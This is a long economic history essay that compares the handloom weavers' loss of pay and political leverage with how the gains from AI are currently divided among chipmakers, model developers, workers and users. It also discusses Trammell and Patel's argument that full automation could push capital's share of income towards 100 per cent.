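In the same accounts, profit's share of value added rose from 9 to 17 per cent, less than half as much as labour's share fell. The rest of labour's lost share went on the machines and the cost of running them. Both businesses sold their silk at the same price by weight, so the one with power looms earned the temporary extra profit that Ricardo expected for early users of a machine.

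Weavers who kept their jobs could also move to power-loom factories, which paid more for lighter work. Handloom factories therefore had to raise wages to keep their staff. Those that could not afford higher wages lost workers, and some closed.

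## How control of machines becomes power over people

Whoever controls a machine may gain power over how people spend the working day, the terms of their employment, and the government that makes the rules. These kinds of power don't always occur together. A handloom weaver in 1830 could stop for a meal when he liked, because nobody supervised him. But merchants set the rate for each piece, and he had to work very long hours to live on it. He almost certainly had no vote either. Factory workers earned more, but the owner decided when they started, stopped and ate.

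### The working day

Thompson describes weaving households in which young children wound the bobbins, older ones checked the cloth for faults, and the wife took a turn at the loom between other jobs. They could talk and sing while they worked. In a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he says weavers resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences". People had once thought of factories as a kind of workhouse for pauper children, so entering one was humiliating as well as unpleasant.

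Thompson also saw the factory as part of a longer change from working until a task was done to working by the clock. That change did not depend on machines, since a few English workplaces had time-sheets, timekeepers and fines before 1700. Other historians object that workers bargained over the new hours rather than simply getting used to them.

The Open University article notes that liberal historians disagree with Thompson about when and why the weavers' trade died out. Acemoglu and Johnson largely accept his account of the factory but warn against idealising what came before it. The weavers' freedom also shrank with their pay, since they could still choose when to start work but could hardly afford to stop. In 1835 an MP told the Commons about a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and now earned 5s 6d, although he worked two hours a day longer.

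### Monitoring by software

In the early factories, supervision paid for itself mainly where machines were expensive. Software on a phone or laptop can now record what somebody does all day at almost no extra cost, so an employer can closely supervise even people who work at home with cheap equipment. A courier may own the van, but if a company's app assigns the deliveries and times each stop, the company controls much of the courier's day.

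Shoshana Zuboff pointed out in 1988 that digital technology had a dark side for workers. Acemoglu and Johnson, who cite her, argue that cheaper monitoring has made employers more intrusive, and that AI could extend this to minute-by-minute control of all kinds of work. They accept that monitoring can protect people, for example from harassment, but say employers already use it to drive workers harder and even to encourage unsafe shortcuts. Their argument is stronger on what employers can do than on how common this is, because they don't estimate how many workers are affected.

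Monitoring can also reduce pay. An employer who cannot see how hard people work has to make the job worth keeping. Suppose slacking is worth £10 a week to a worker, and each week the employer has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and sacking them. The worker will take the risk unless losing the job would cost at least £200, because 5 per cent of £200 is £10. If software raises the chance to 50 per cent, a loss of £20 is enough to deter them. The employer can then offer a job only slightly better than the alternatives.

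### What the weavers asked Parliament for

Until 1824, the law punished workers who joined together to raise their wages, while employers freely joined together to keep wages down. Weavers, who could not legally bargain as a group, asked Parliament to act instead.

| Year | Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1808 | Cotton weavers, through a minister | Minimum rates of pay | Minister withdrew the proposal |
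| 1809 | Lancashire cotton workers | Minimum wage | No action |
| 1820 | An MP, for the cotton weavers | Committee on ways to relieve them | MP withdrew the motion |
| 1823 | Stockport weavers | Minimum wage | No action |
| 1830 | 7,000 Preston weavers | Duty on exported yarn, none on raw cotton | No action |
| 1834 | 10,000 people in and around Bolton | Committee, and perhaps local boards | Committees sat in 1834 and 1835 |
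| 1835 | An MP, after petitions from 112,000 people | Bill for boards to regulate wages | House refused to let him introduce it |

George Rose, the minister who proposed the 1808 bill, told the House that he did not believe in a minimum wage and was only complying with the weavers' wishes. According to Hansard, he also said that their employers had agreed, but the cotton manufacturer Sir Robert Peel doubted this. Some employers did want regulation, because a manufacturer who paid a decent rate could lose business to one who paid less. Hansard records that forty-five Bolton manufacturers sent their own petition in 1834.

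The Preston weavers wanted an 8 per cent duty on exported yarn. They said yarn exports had grown from 5 million pounds in 1803 to 60 million in 1828, so foreign weavers could compete with them using Lancashire's own cheap yarn. The MP who presented their petition disagreed with it, arguing in Hansard that even a 2 per cent duty would drive yarn-making abroad.

MPs also discussed a tax on power looms. In 1820 John Maxwell argued that a handloom weaver paid heavy taxes on the things he had to buy, which raised the cost of his cloth, while a power loom consumed none of these goods and so avoided the taxes. Hansard reports that he wanted a committee to consider how far to put the two on an equal footing. In a later debate, also in Hansard, he said he had once favoured taxing the machines that competed most directly with workers, but now doubted it and would rather cut the workers' taxes.

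Others continued to support the tax after he stopped. One MP on the 1835 committee wanted it heavy enough to make handwork as cheap as machine work, according to a colleague who opposed it. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* quotes testimony printed in 1840 that the power loom "ought to pay as much as the hand-loom weaver pays". The tax therefore had support from both weavers and MPs, but it was not a main request in the petitions above, and the 1835 bill left it out.

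### Why Parliament refused

Most of the objections were economic. In 1808 the MP Davies Giddy said that high wages had drawn too many people into weaving and that a minimum wage would attract more. The Chancellor of the Exchequer expected employers to respond to a minimum by keeping only their best workers. In 1809, Hansard records, Giddy compared the idea to Robespierre's price controls. Ricardo conceded in 1823 that machinery could harm the working classes in general, but he told the House that he would not tolerate any law against it, because other countries would go on using machines. According to Hansard, he advised workers to exercise more "forethought" and "prudence".

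In 1835, John Bowring gave the most detailed objection to setting wages by law. He said that if the law set a rate of 10 shillings and a starving weaver could find work only at 9, the weaver would take the 9. He had seen the results of a similar attempt in Lyons, where employers broke an official table of wages within a week and the dispute ended in bloodshed.

These are good arguments against a minimum wage in an overcrowded trade. A higher rate would have given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. But these arguments don't explain why Parliament refused to consider other kinds of help. In 1820 Maxwell asked only for an inquiry and suggested public loans to settle unemployed weavers on the land. Ricardo replied that such ideas would violate the "sacredness of property".

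Parliament was willing to fix other prices, and its Corn Laws kept grain expensive for the benefit of landowners. In the 1835 debate, one MP called a minimum wage absurd but still voted for the bill, asking whether the House had not already set a minimum price on the people's food.

The government opposed even the bill's introduction, and the House rejected it by 129 votes to 41. Bowring had many weavers among his constituents, and they had petitioned for wage boards. He said he would not vote, out of respect for them. But Hansard lists him as paired with a supporter of the bill, meaning that both men stayed away, so his abstention took a vote from the weavers' side.

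### How votes, unions and factory laws shifted the balance

Because Parliament did not respond, many cotton workers turned towards political reform. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered at a meeting in Manchester, which the authorities broke up in the Peterloo Massacre. Maxwell told the Commons in 1820 that the government had spent £400,000 on troops and barracks "as a reply to the cry of hunger and distress".

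The Reform Act of 1832 enlarged a very small electorate but mostly helped the middle classes. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the growth of northern manufacturing first gave a political voice to factory owners, whose interests clashed with workers' interests more directly than the aristocracy's did. This makes it less surprising that the reformed House rejected the weavers' bill by three to one.

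Parliament repealed the ban on workers' combinations in 1824, though it restored some restrictions a year later. James Dunlop, a Glasgow mill owner, had told the Select Committee on Artizans and Machinery that the ban was "quite inefficient". The master spinners of Renfrewshire had met and chosen him to speak for them, so employers were able to act together while the ban on workers' combinations was still in force.

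Legal unions did little for the handloom weavers. A union can raise pay by limiting the supply of workers, but almost anybody could learn to weave. Maxwell said unions in other trades also turned weavers away, because they feared the newcomers would lower their members' wages.

Factory laws helped some workers who had neither votes nor unions. *Creative accounting in the British Industrial Revolution* (Toms and Shepherd, 2013) traces the early Acts. The first, in 1802, covered only apprentices and was widely regarded as ineffective. The Act of 1819 barred children under 9 and limited those aged 9 to 16 to 12 hours a day. By the early 1830s, workers' committees and Tory critics of rapid industrialisation were campaigning for a ten-hour day that would also cover adults.

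The manufacturers' most influential witness was Robert Hyde Greg, whose family owned the Quarry Bank mill. He gave a parliamentary commission figures that suggested low profits, high fixed costs and a serious threat from foreign competitors. Toms and Shepherd compared his figures with the firm's accounts and found substantial discrepancies. The regulators had no access to those accounts, so Greg's control of the mill also gave him control of the evidence. The reformers were not always reliable either, and their parliamentary inquiry had mainly heard from victims of bad employers.

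Nassau Senior also helped the mill owners by arguing, mistakenly, that a mill earned all its profit in the last hour of the day. Suppose a mill sells £120 of yarn in a 12-hour day and spends £110, including £60 on cotton and coal. Senior's reasoning treats the first 11 hours of sales as covering the costs and the last hour's £10 as the profit. But closing an hour early also saves £5 of cotton and coal, so the profit falls by half instead of disappearing.

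The Factory Act of 1833 was a defeat for the ten-hour campaign, but it limited children aged 9 to 13 to 8 hours a day and required some schooling. Unlike the earlier Acts, it provided for enforcement. Parliament gave women and young people in textile mills a ten-hour day in 1847, and the British cotton industry continued to grow for decades.

By 1909, most working men in the towns could vote and unions were secure in law. That year Parliament approved boards to set minimum pay in a few badly paid trades, much as the weavers had asked. Earlier MPs had treated low pay as a result of supply and demand, but a speaker in the 1909 debate described such trades as parasites on the rest of the economy (Hansard, 1909). The boards came too late for the handloom weavers, whose trade had almost vanished half a century before.

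### The argument that AI removes workers' leverage

Workers who won reforms in the nineteenth century had something to withhold, because factories, armies and governments could not run without people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could take this away. They have in mind AI and robots that can replace people across the economy, not just in a few trades. The argument goes like this:

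1. Governments and companies invest in people because people produce taxes and profits, or because they can threaten the leaders' hold on power.
2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, so companies stop hiring.
3. Governments get more of their money from AI companies and less from taxes on wages.
4. Schools, health care and other spending on people no longer bring in revenue, so governments have less reason to pay for them.
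5. People without incomes lose the means to demand better treatment, while AI surveillance and autonomous weapons make revolt less of a threat.

*The Intelligence Curse* models its argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can live on oil money has less need for an educated, productive population. The paper suggests watching where government revenue comes from. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

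The record of oil states is mixed, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Early-childhood deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman between 1971 and 2010, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to whether rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can return to repression later.

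The claim that powerful people help only those they need or fear is too strong, though it fits the handloom weavers. By 1835 their trade had far more workers than it needed, few of them could vote, and Parliament rejected their appeals for help. But children in the mills had even less power than the weavers, and public sympathy and a quarrel within the ruling class were enough to win them some protection through the Factory Acts.

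### Elections, competition and shareholders

A vote doesn't depend on having a job. Retired people produce little for the market, but rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and medical care. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person.

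Drago and Laine answer that few countries are governed as well as Norway. The oil evidence also cannot show whether elections would survive full automation. Norway still needs workers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate with a government that cancelled elections. If machines did all of their jobs, that protection would be gone. Elections are therefore a good reply while governments need people to carry out orders, but they would be a weaker one if that need disappeared.

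Competition between AI companies would weaken the comparison with oil. If several firms sell similar systems, prices should fall and much of the gain should go to buyers, as it did in cotton. Drago and Laine instead expect AI companies to collect rents from the whole economy. But even perfect competition would not make employers need workers again, just as cheaper cloth did not give the weavers their trade back. Lower AI prices are also of limited use to somebody without an income.

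Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everybody a basic income might fall behind its rivals. This is possible, but opponents of reform have exaggerated the danger before. Greg cited foreign competition as an argument against shorter hours, but the ten-hour day did not ruin the cotton industry. Countries also still tax companies, even though companies can move. How much they could raise from AI would depend on how easily the business could move elsewhere.

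Share ownership might also spread the gains more widely than the argument assumes. Pension funds own shares on behalf of millions of workers, who could receive income from AI companies even if their wages fell. Those workers could also vote for governments that protected their savings. But many people own few shares or none, and a small saver has almost no say in how a company uses its machines. Widespread shareholding would therefore do more to protect incomes than to give people control.

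### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their owners have already tried to influence governments. In the 2026 US elections, super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes the figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

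The money came mainly from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, while the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

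The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the total at $21.3 million, somewhat less than these figures imply. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, even though it had spent less. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

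The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Her Democratic opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

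These results are evidence that AI companies cannot simply buy elections, at least when voters dislike what they are building and the industry is divided. They are weaker evidence about influence between elections. Money given to a candidate in a safe seat can do little to change the result, but it may earn the winner's goodwill. A politician who saw opponents spend $8 million against Bores might also hesitate to write a similar law, even if the money did not decide Bores's race.

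## Who is gaining from AI so far

The largest profits from AI so far have gone to NVIDIA, which sells chips to much of the industry, rather than to the companies that paid for those election campaigns. Users have probably gained a good deal too, partly because investors are covering some of the cost of serving them. The evidence on workers is mixed, and most of it cannot separate the effects of AI from other causes.

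### Following a payment back to the chip

People who pay for an AI service usually use an application, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The application sends each request to a model trained by a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model runs in a data centre, usually on computers that the developer rents from a cloud provider, and most of those computers use NVIDIA's chips.

Applications are the most crowded stage, with thousands of competitors, because anyone who can write software can rent a model and sell a service that uses it. A successful firm depends on its customers' habits and data, and on how much trouble its product would be to replace. Most of these firms are private and publish no accounts, so nobody has a reliable figure for what they earn as a group. They also compete with their own suppliers, because the model developers sell chatbots and coding tools directly.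 OpenAI has added advertising to its chatbot, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August the advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest models on the market, followed by Meta, SpaceX's AI division and several Chinese companies. Anthropic's revenue for the three months to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. In its share prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributed the loss to $5 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

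OpenAI is losing far more. In the same quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. With that included, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned. The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

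A new competitor would need skilled researchers and a lot of computing power, which gives the leading developers some protection. Their hold on customers is weaker. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must pay for the computing it has ordered. By November its commitments came to about $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and data centres. About $70.7 billion of that is due within twelve months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

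Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud providers, while Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius are smaller. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of about $46 billion on revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, according to the company's annual accounts, although much of this came from ordinary storage and computing. The cloud providers owe their position to their capital, sites with electricity and long contracts. Anthropic alone has promised to pay Google's cloud about $121.3 billion.

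NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026 and an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of revenue. AMD is its main direct rival, while Google and Amazon design their own chips. Many programmers have used NVIDIA's software for years, which makes it hard to switch. NVIDIA also reserves supplies far in advance, so a rival with a good design would still have to find a manufacturer. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports supply commitments of $390 billion, up from $279 billion.

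A rough calculation shows how a customer's payment to Anthropic might be split. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Of every $100 in revenue, $48 went to computing and Anthropic kept $8 as operating profit. If the cloud provider earned the same margin as Amazon's cloud division in 2025, it would keep $17 of the $48. If two-thirds of the remaining $31 went on chips sold at NVIDIA's margin, the chipmaker would keep $14.

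The cloud and chip figures are illustrative. A customer as large as Anthropic presumably gets a discount, and Google and Amazon keep the chip profit when they supply their own chips. But on most plausible assumptions, Anthropic's suppliers made more from its customers than Anthropic did.

Even so, these payments cannot explain most of NVIDIA's profit, which was nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. More than half of its data-centre sales went to the largest cloud and internet companies, which are buying chips in the hope of future demand. NVIDIA keeps its profit even if that demand never comes. Much of its gain so far has come from other companies' investors rather than from people using AI.

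### Renting the loom

Handloom weavers owned a cheap machine, while AI users rent an extremely expensive one that no household, and hardly any company, could build. Subscriptions to the leading chatbots have typically started at about $20 a month, and basic versions are free.

The stocking knitters who rented their frames are a closer comparison. AI users are in a stronger position, though, because they can switch suppliers in minutes, which helps keep their fees low.

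Even when access to AI is cheap, users may not keep the gain. A translator who works twice as fast with AI is competing with other translators who rent the same model, and clients will soon expect to pay less per page. The weavers had the same problem, since anyone else could get a loom. The developer can also raise the price of a rented model or withdraw it, even if somebody's business depends on it.

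### Open models and falling prices

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. The best of these open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies. They are some months behind the leading closed models but good enough for many jobs. Any data-centre owner can offer them, so competition pushes the price of using them towards the cost of the computing. Open-weight models also limit what closed developers can charge for work that an open model does nearly as well.

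Prices are falling at the closed developers too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The price reductions at Anthropic were worth only about 3.5 per cent of the quarter's revenue, which still grew by $5.4 billion. That saving is small compared with the one in cotton, where the real price of fine yarn fell by 85 per cent in ten years. But the 3.5 per cent figure probably understates what buyers gained, because a new model sold at the old price can do more than its predecessor.

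Open-weight models threaten developers' profits much more than chipmakers', because the models still need chips to run and cheaper models get more use. NVIDIA therefore benefits when models are cheap and plentiful, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

### Scarce chips, power and private shares

Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that computing power is scarce. The company says that renting it at short notice costs significantly more than under multi-year contracts, but it still bought $5 billion worth at short notice in three months. Data centres also need large electricity connections, which can take years to arrange, so firms that already have both chips and power can charge more for them.

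New supply should eventually reduce these rents. NVIDIA expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products) to fall from about 75 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent next quarter, but it's too early to call this a trend.

Private ownership has also limited the gains to fewer people. OpenAI, which investors value at $1.25 trillion, has put off selling shares to the public until 2027. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after it raised $81.3 billion, the largest first public share sale in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

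The figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) imply that Anthropic offered about 5 per cent of its shares in its IPO, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Founders, staff and earlier investors had therefore received almost all of the increase in value up to that point. Some of those investors, including Amazon and Google, are public companies, so many people with pensions already had a small indirect stake.

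Public shareholders also have little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. The special shares that carry these powers give no right to profits, so control of Anthropic is largely separate from the right to its profits.

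Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to a group of companies including NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft. When a supplier invests in its own customer, some of the money comes back to it as sales, which makes it harder to tell how much of the demand for chips comes from users.

### Jobs and profits in the firms that use AI

Payroll records offer some of the clearest evidence on jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data on millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

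The comparison accounts for changes that affect a whole firm, so it largely rules out the possibility that these young people just worked for struggling firms. The result also held when the researchers excluded technology companies. But they measured which jobs AI could affect, not how each employer used it, so another change that hit junior office workers could produce the same pattern.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but earnings and hours did not change measurably, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

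The Danish and American results can both be right. The Danish averages cover workers of all ages, so they could easily miss a drop in hiring among the youngest. They also end in 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks on their own. If the American pattern holds, the early losses from AI differ from the weavers'. Far too many newcomers entered handloom weaving and everybody's pay collapsed, whereas employers have kept experienced workers in the office jobs exposed to AI and stopped hiring beginners.

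Few employers report large gains of their own. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, only 39 per cent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit. The survey relies on managers' own judgement, and "any effect" may be a very small one. The low share is still surprising, since Ricardo would have expected early users of a new machine to earn extra profit for a while. Many companies may have bought AI without changing much of their work. Others may have saved money and passed the savings on to customers because their competitors had the same tools.

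### Labour's share of income

Workers received 52.8 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). A Commerce Department measure, which covers the whole economy, puts pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income on that measure.

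The business measure of labour's share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent while the labour cost of each unit of output fell by 0.7 per cent. Labour's share fell unless businesses' prices dropped at least as fast as that cost. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and over the whole year productivity grew by a more ordinary 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

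AI cannot explain most of the long decline in labour's share of income. In the business sector, that share fell from above 60 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent by the early 2010s, a decade before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed foreign competition, older kinds of automation, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

AI could explain more of the recent fall in labour's share of national income, partly through the profits on chips. NVIDIA's annual operating profit is about $166 billion higher than it was a year ago, an increase equal to about half of 1 per cent of America's national income of roughly $32 trillion. If all of that increase counts as American income and comes on top of what everybody else earns, it lowers labour's share by about a quarter of a percentage point without anybody losing a job.

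Nobody knows how many jobs AI has replaced. If it had replaced 1.5 million office jobs paying $100,000 each, and firms produced just as much without them, $150 billion a year would move from pay to profits and labour's share would fall by nearly another half a point. The true effect of losing that many jobs would be smaller, since many of those workers would find other work.

Even with job losses on that scale, the two effects together come to about three-quarters of a point, compared with a fall of more than seven points since 2000. Profits at other AI suppliers would add something to that total, and losses like OpenAI's would reduce it. AI may therefore account for some of the latest fall, but profits from chip sales are much easier to find in the figures than the replacement of workers.

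### What users gain

Official statistics mostly miss the value of a free or cheap chatbot, because they count what people pay. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated the consumer surplus by offering Americans a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for money. They varied the sum to work out how much people would need to be paid to go without it. The average was $98 a month, which comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024 across about 82 million users.

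The method can value things that have no price, but people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few very high answers can raise the average. Some of the value also depends on other people not having the tool. A student who uses AI to get ahead of classmates would want a lot of money to be the only one without it, but much less if the whole class gave it up. The total therefore probably overstates what users gain as a group. But it leaves out users in other countries and customers who benefit when a business uses AI, and many more people use AI now than in 2024.

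NVIDIA's operating profit in roughly the same year was about $81 billion worldwide, nearly as much as American users gained by this estimate. Nordhaus found that producers usually keep about 2 per cent of the value of new technology. AI is at a much earlier stage than most of the technologies he averaged, and in his model innovators keep the largest share at the start. Even so, the sums give reason to doubt that buyers will get as large a share of the gains from AI as they did from cotton, at least while chips are scarce.

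Investors are also paying for part of what users receive. OpenAI's prices do not cover its costs, so it needs someone to fund the loss. If its costs do not fall, some of today's consumer surplus will disappear when investors want their money back.

| Who | Gain or loss | How sure the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $77.5 billion operating profit in one quarter | Very sure, from company accounts, but it depends on continued investment |
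| Cloud providers | About $46 billion operating profit in 2025 at Amazon's cloud division | Sure of the total, but AI's part is unknown |
| Anthropic | $567 million operating loss in one quarter | Fairly sure, from unaudited accounts |
| OpenAI | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss in one quarter | Less sure, from press reports of investor documents |
| Anthropic's founders, staff and earlier investors | About $1.4 trillion in shares at the offer price, before subtracting what they put in | Sure of the price, but the gain is mostly on paper |
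| American users | About $97 billion in 2024 | Rough, and could be well off in either direction |
| Companies using AI | 39 per cent reported some effect on profit in 2025 | Weak, because managers judge it themselves and the size is unknown |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed American jobs | 13 per cent relative fall in employment | Good data, but AI's part is uncertain |
| Danish workers in exposed jobs | Average change in pay of less than 1 per cent | Good for the period to 2024, weak as a guide to 2026 |

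## What happens if machines can do all the work

The power loom destroyed the handloom weaving trade but left most other trades intact. Many weavers never recovered, but their children and grandchildren found jobs that no machine could do. The same happened in farming on a larger scale. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1 per cent two centuries later.

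The economist Alex Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that telephone operators who lost their work to machines between 1920 and 1940 found other jobs but earned less. Other jobs existed because each new machine could do only some kinds of work. If AI and robots could do every job, including any new ones, displaced people would have no other work to move to, and the history of cotton would be a poor guide to what would happen to them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents a statement in which economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warn that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

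### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily capital can replace labour:

σ = percentage change in capital per worker ÷ percentage change in the wage relative to the cost of capital

If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of renting machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, σ is 0.5.

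In the formula, σ also determines whether labour's share of income rises or falls when savers build more machines. With σ at 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in capital per worker raises the wage by 20 per cent relative to the return on each machine. Labour's share rises because the relative wage has grown by more than capital per worker. With σ at 2, the relative wage rises by only 5 per cent, so labour's share falls.

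Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. The capital stock then quadruples while the number of workers stays the same. The table uses the standard formula, output = 100 × (0.4kʳ + 0.6)^(1/r), where k is capital relative to its starting level and r is (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

| | Before | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
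| Capital | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Output | 100 | 143 | 174 | 196 | 220 |
| Wages | 60 | 122 | 104 | 84 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 20 | 70 | 112 | 160 |
| Return per unit of capital | 40 | 5 | 17 | 28 | 40 |
| Labour share | 60% | 86% | 60% | 43% | 27% |

In this model, more capital never lowers wages. It raises them most when σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, is low, because the new machines are nearly useless without people to work them. Owners with four times as much capital then earn half as much as before. When σ is above one, wages still rise, but owners' income rises faster. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, extra capital doesn't change wages.

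### The argument of Trammell and Patel

Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, below one. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust for the United States. They use it to argue that Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past. Piketty had claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In Trammell and Patel's account, extra capital was of little use without more labor, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, and the growth in inequality corrected itself.

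Trammell and Patel think that AI and robots will remove this correction. Once machines can do everything, including building more machines, capital will be useful without workers, and owners' share of income will climb towards 100 per cent. They define full automation as a state in which capital is plentiful and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work, and even earn high wages, but their pay would be a tiny part of total income. The essay gives no date for this.

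Income would then depend on who owns capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Shares are even more concentrated. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Property makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth, but most of it is their own homes, which can't be used in automated production. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

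They expect it to keep rising, because the rich will probably save more and earn higher returns on their savings. Suppose one family has £10 million earning 10 per cent a year, another has £100,000 earning 8 per cent, and both reinvest everything. Over fifty years, the first family goes from 100 times as rich as the second to 250 times as rich. Large investors can pay for better advice and buy into private companies during their years of fastest growth. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Anthropic partly fits this pattern, since most of the rise in its value came before the public could buy shares.

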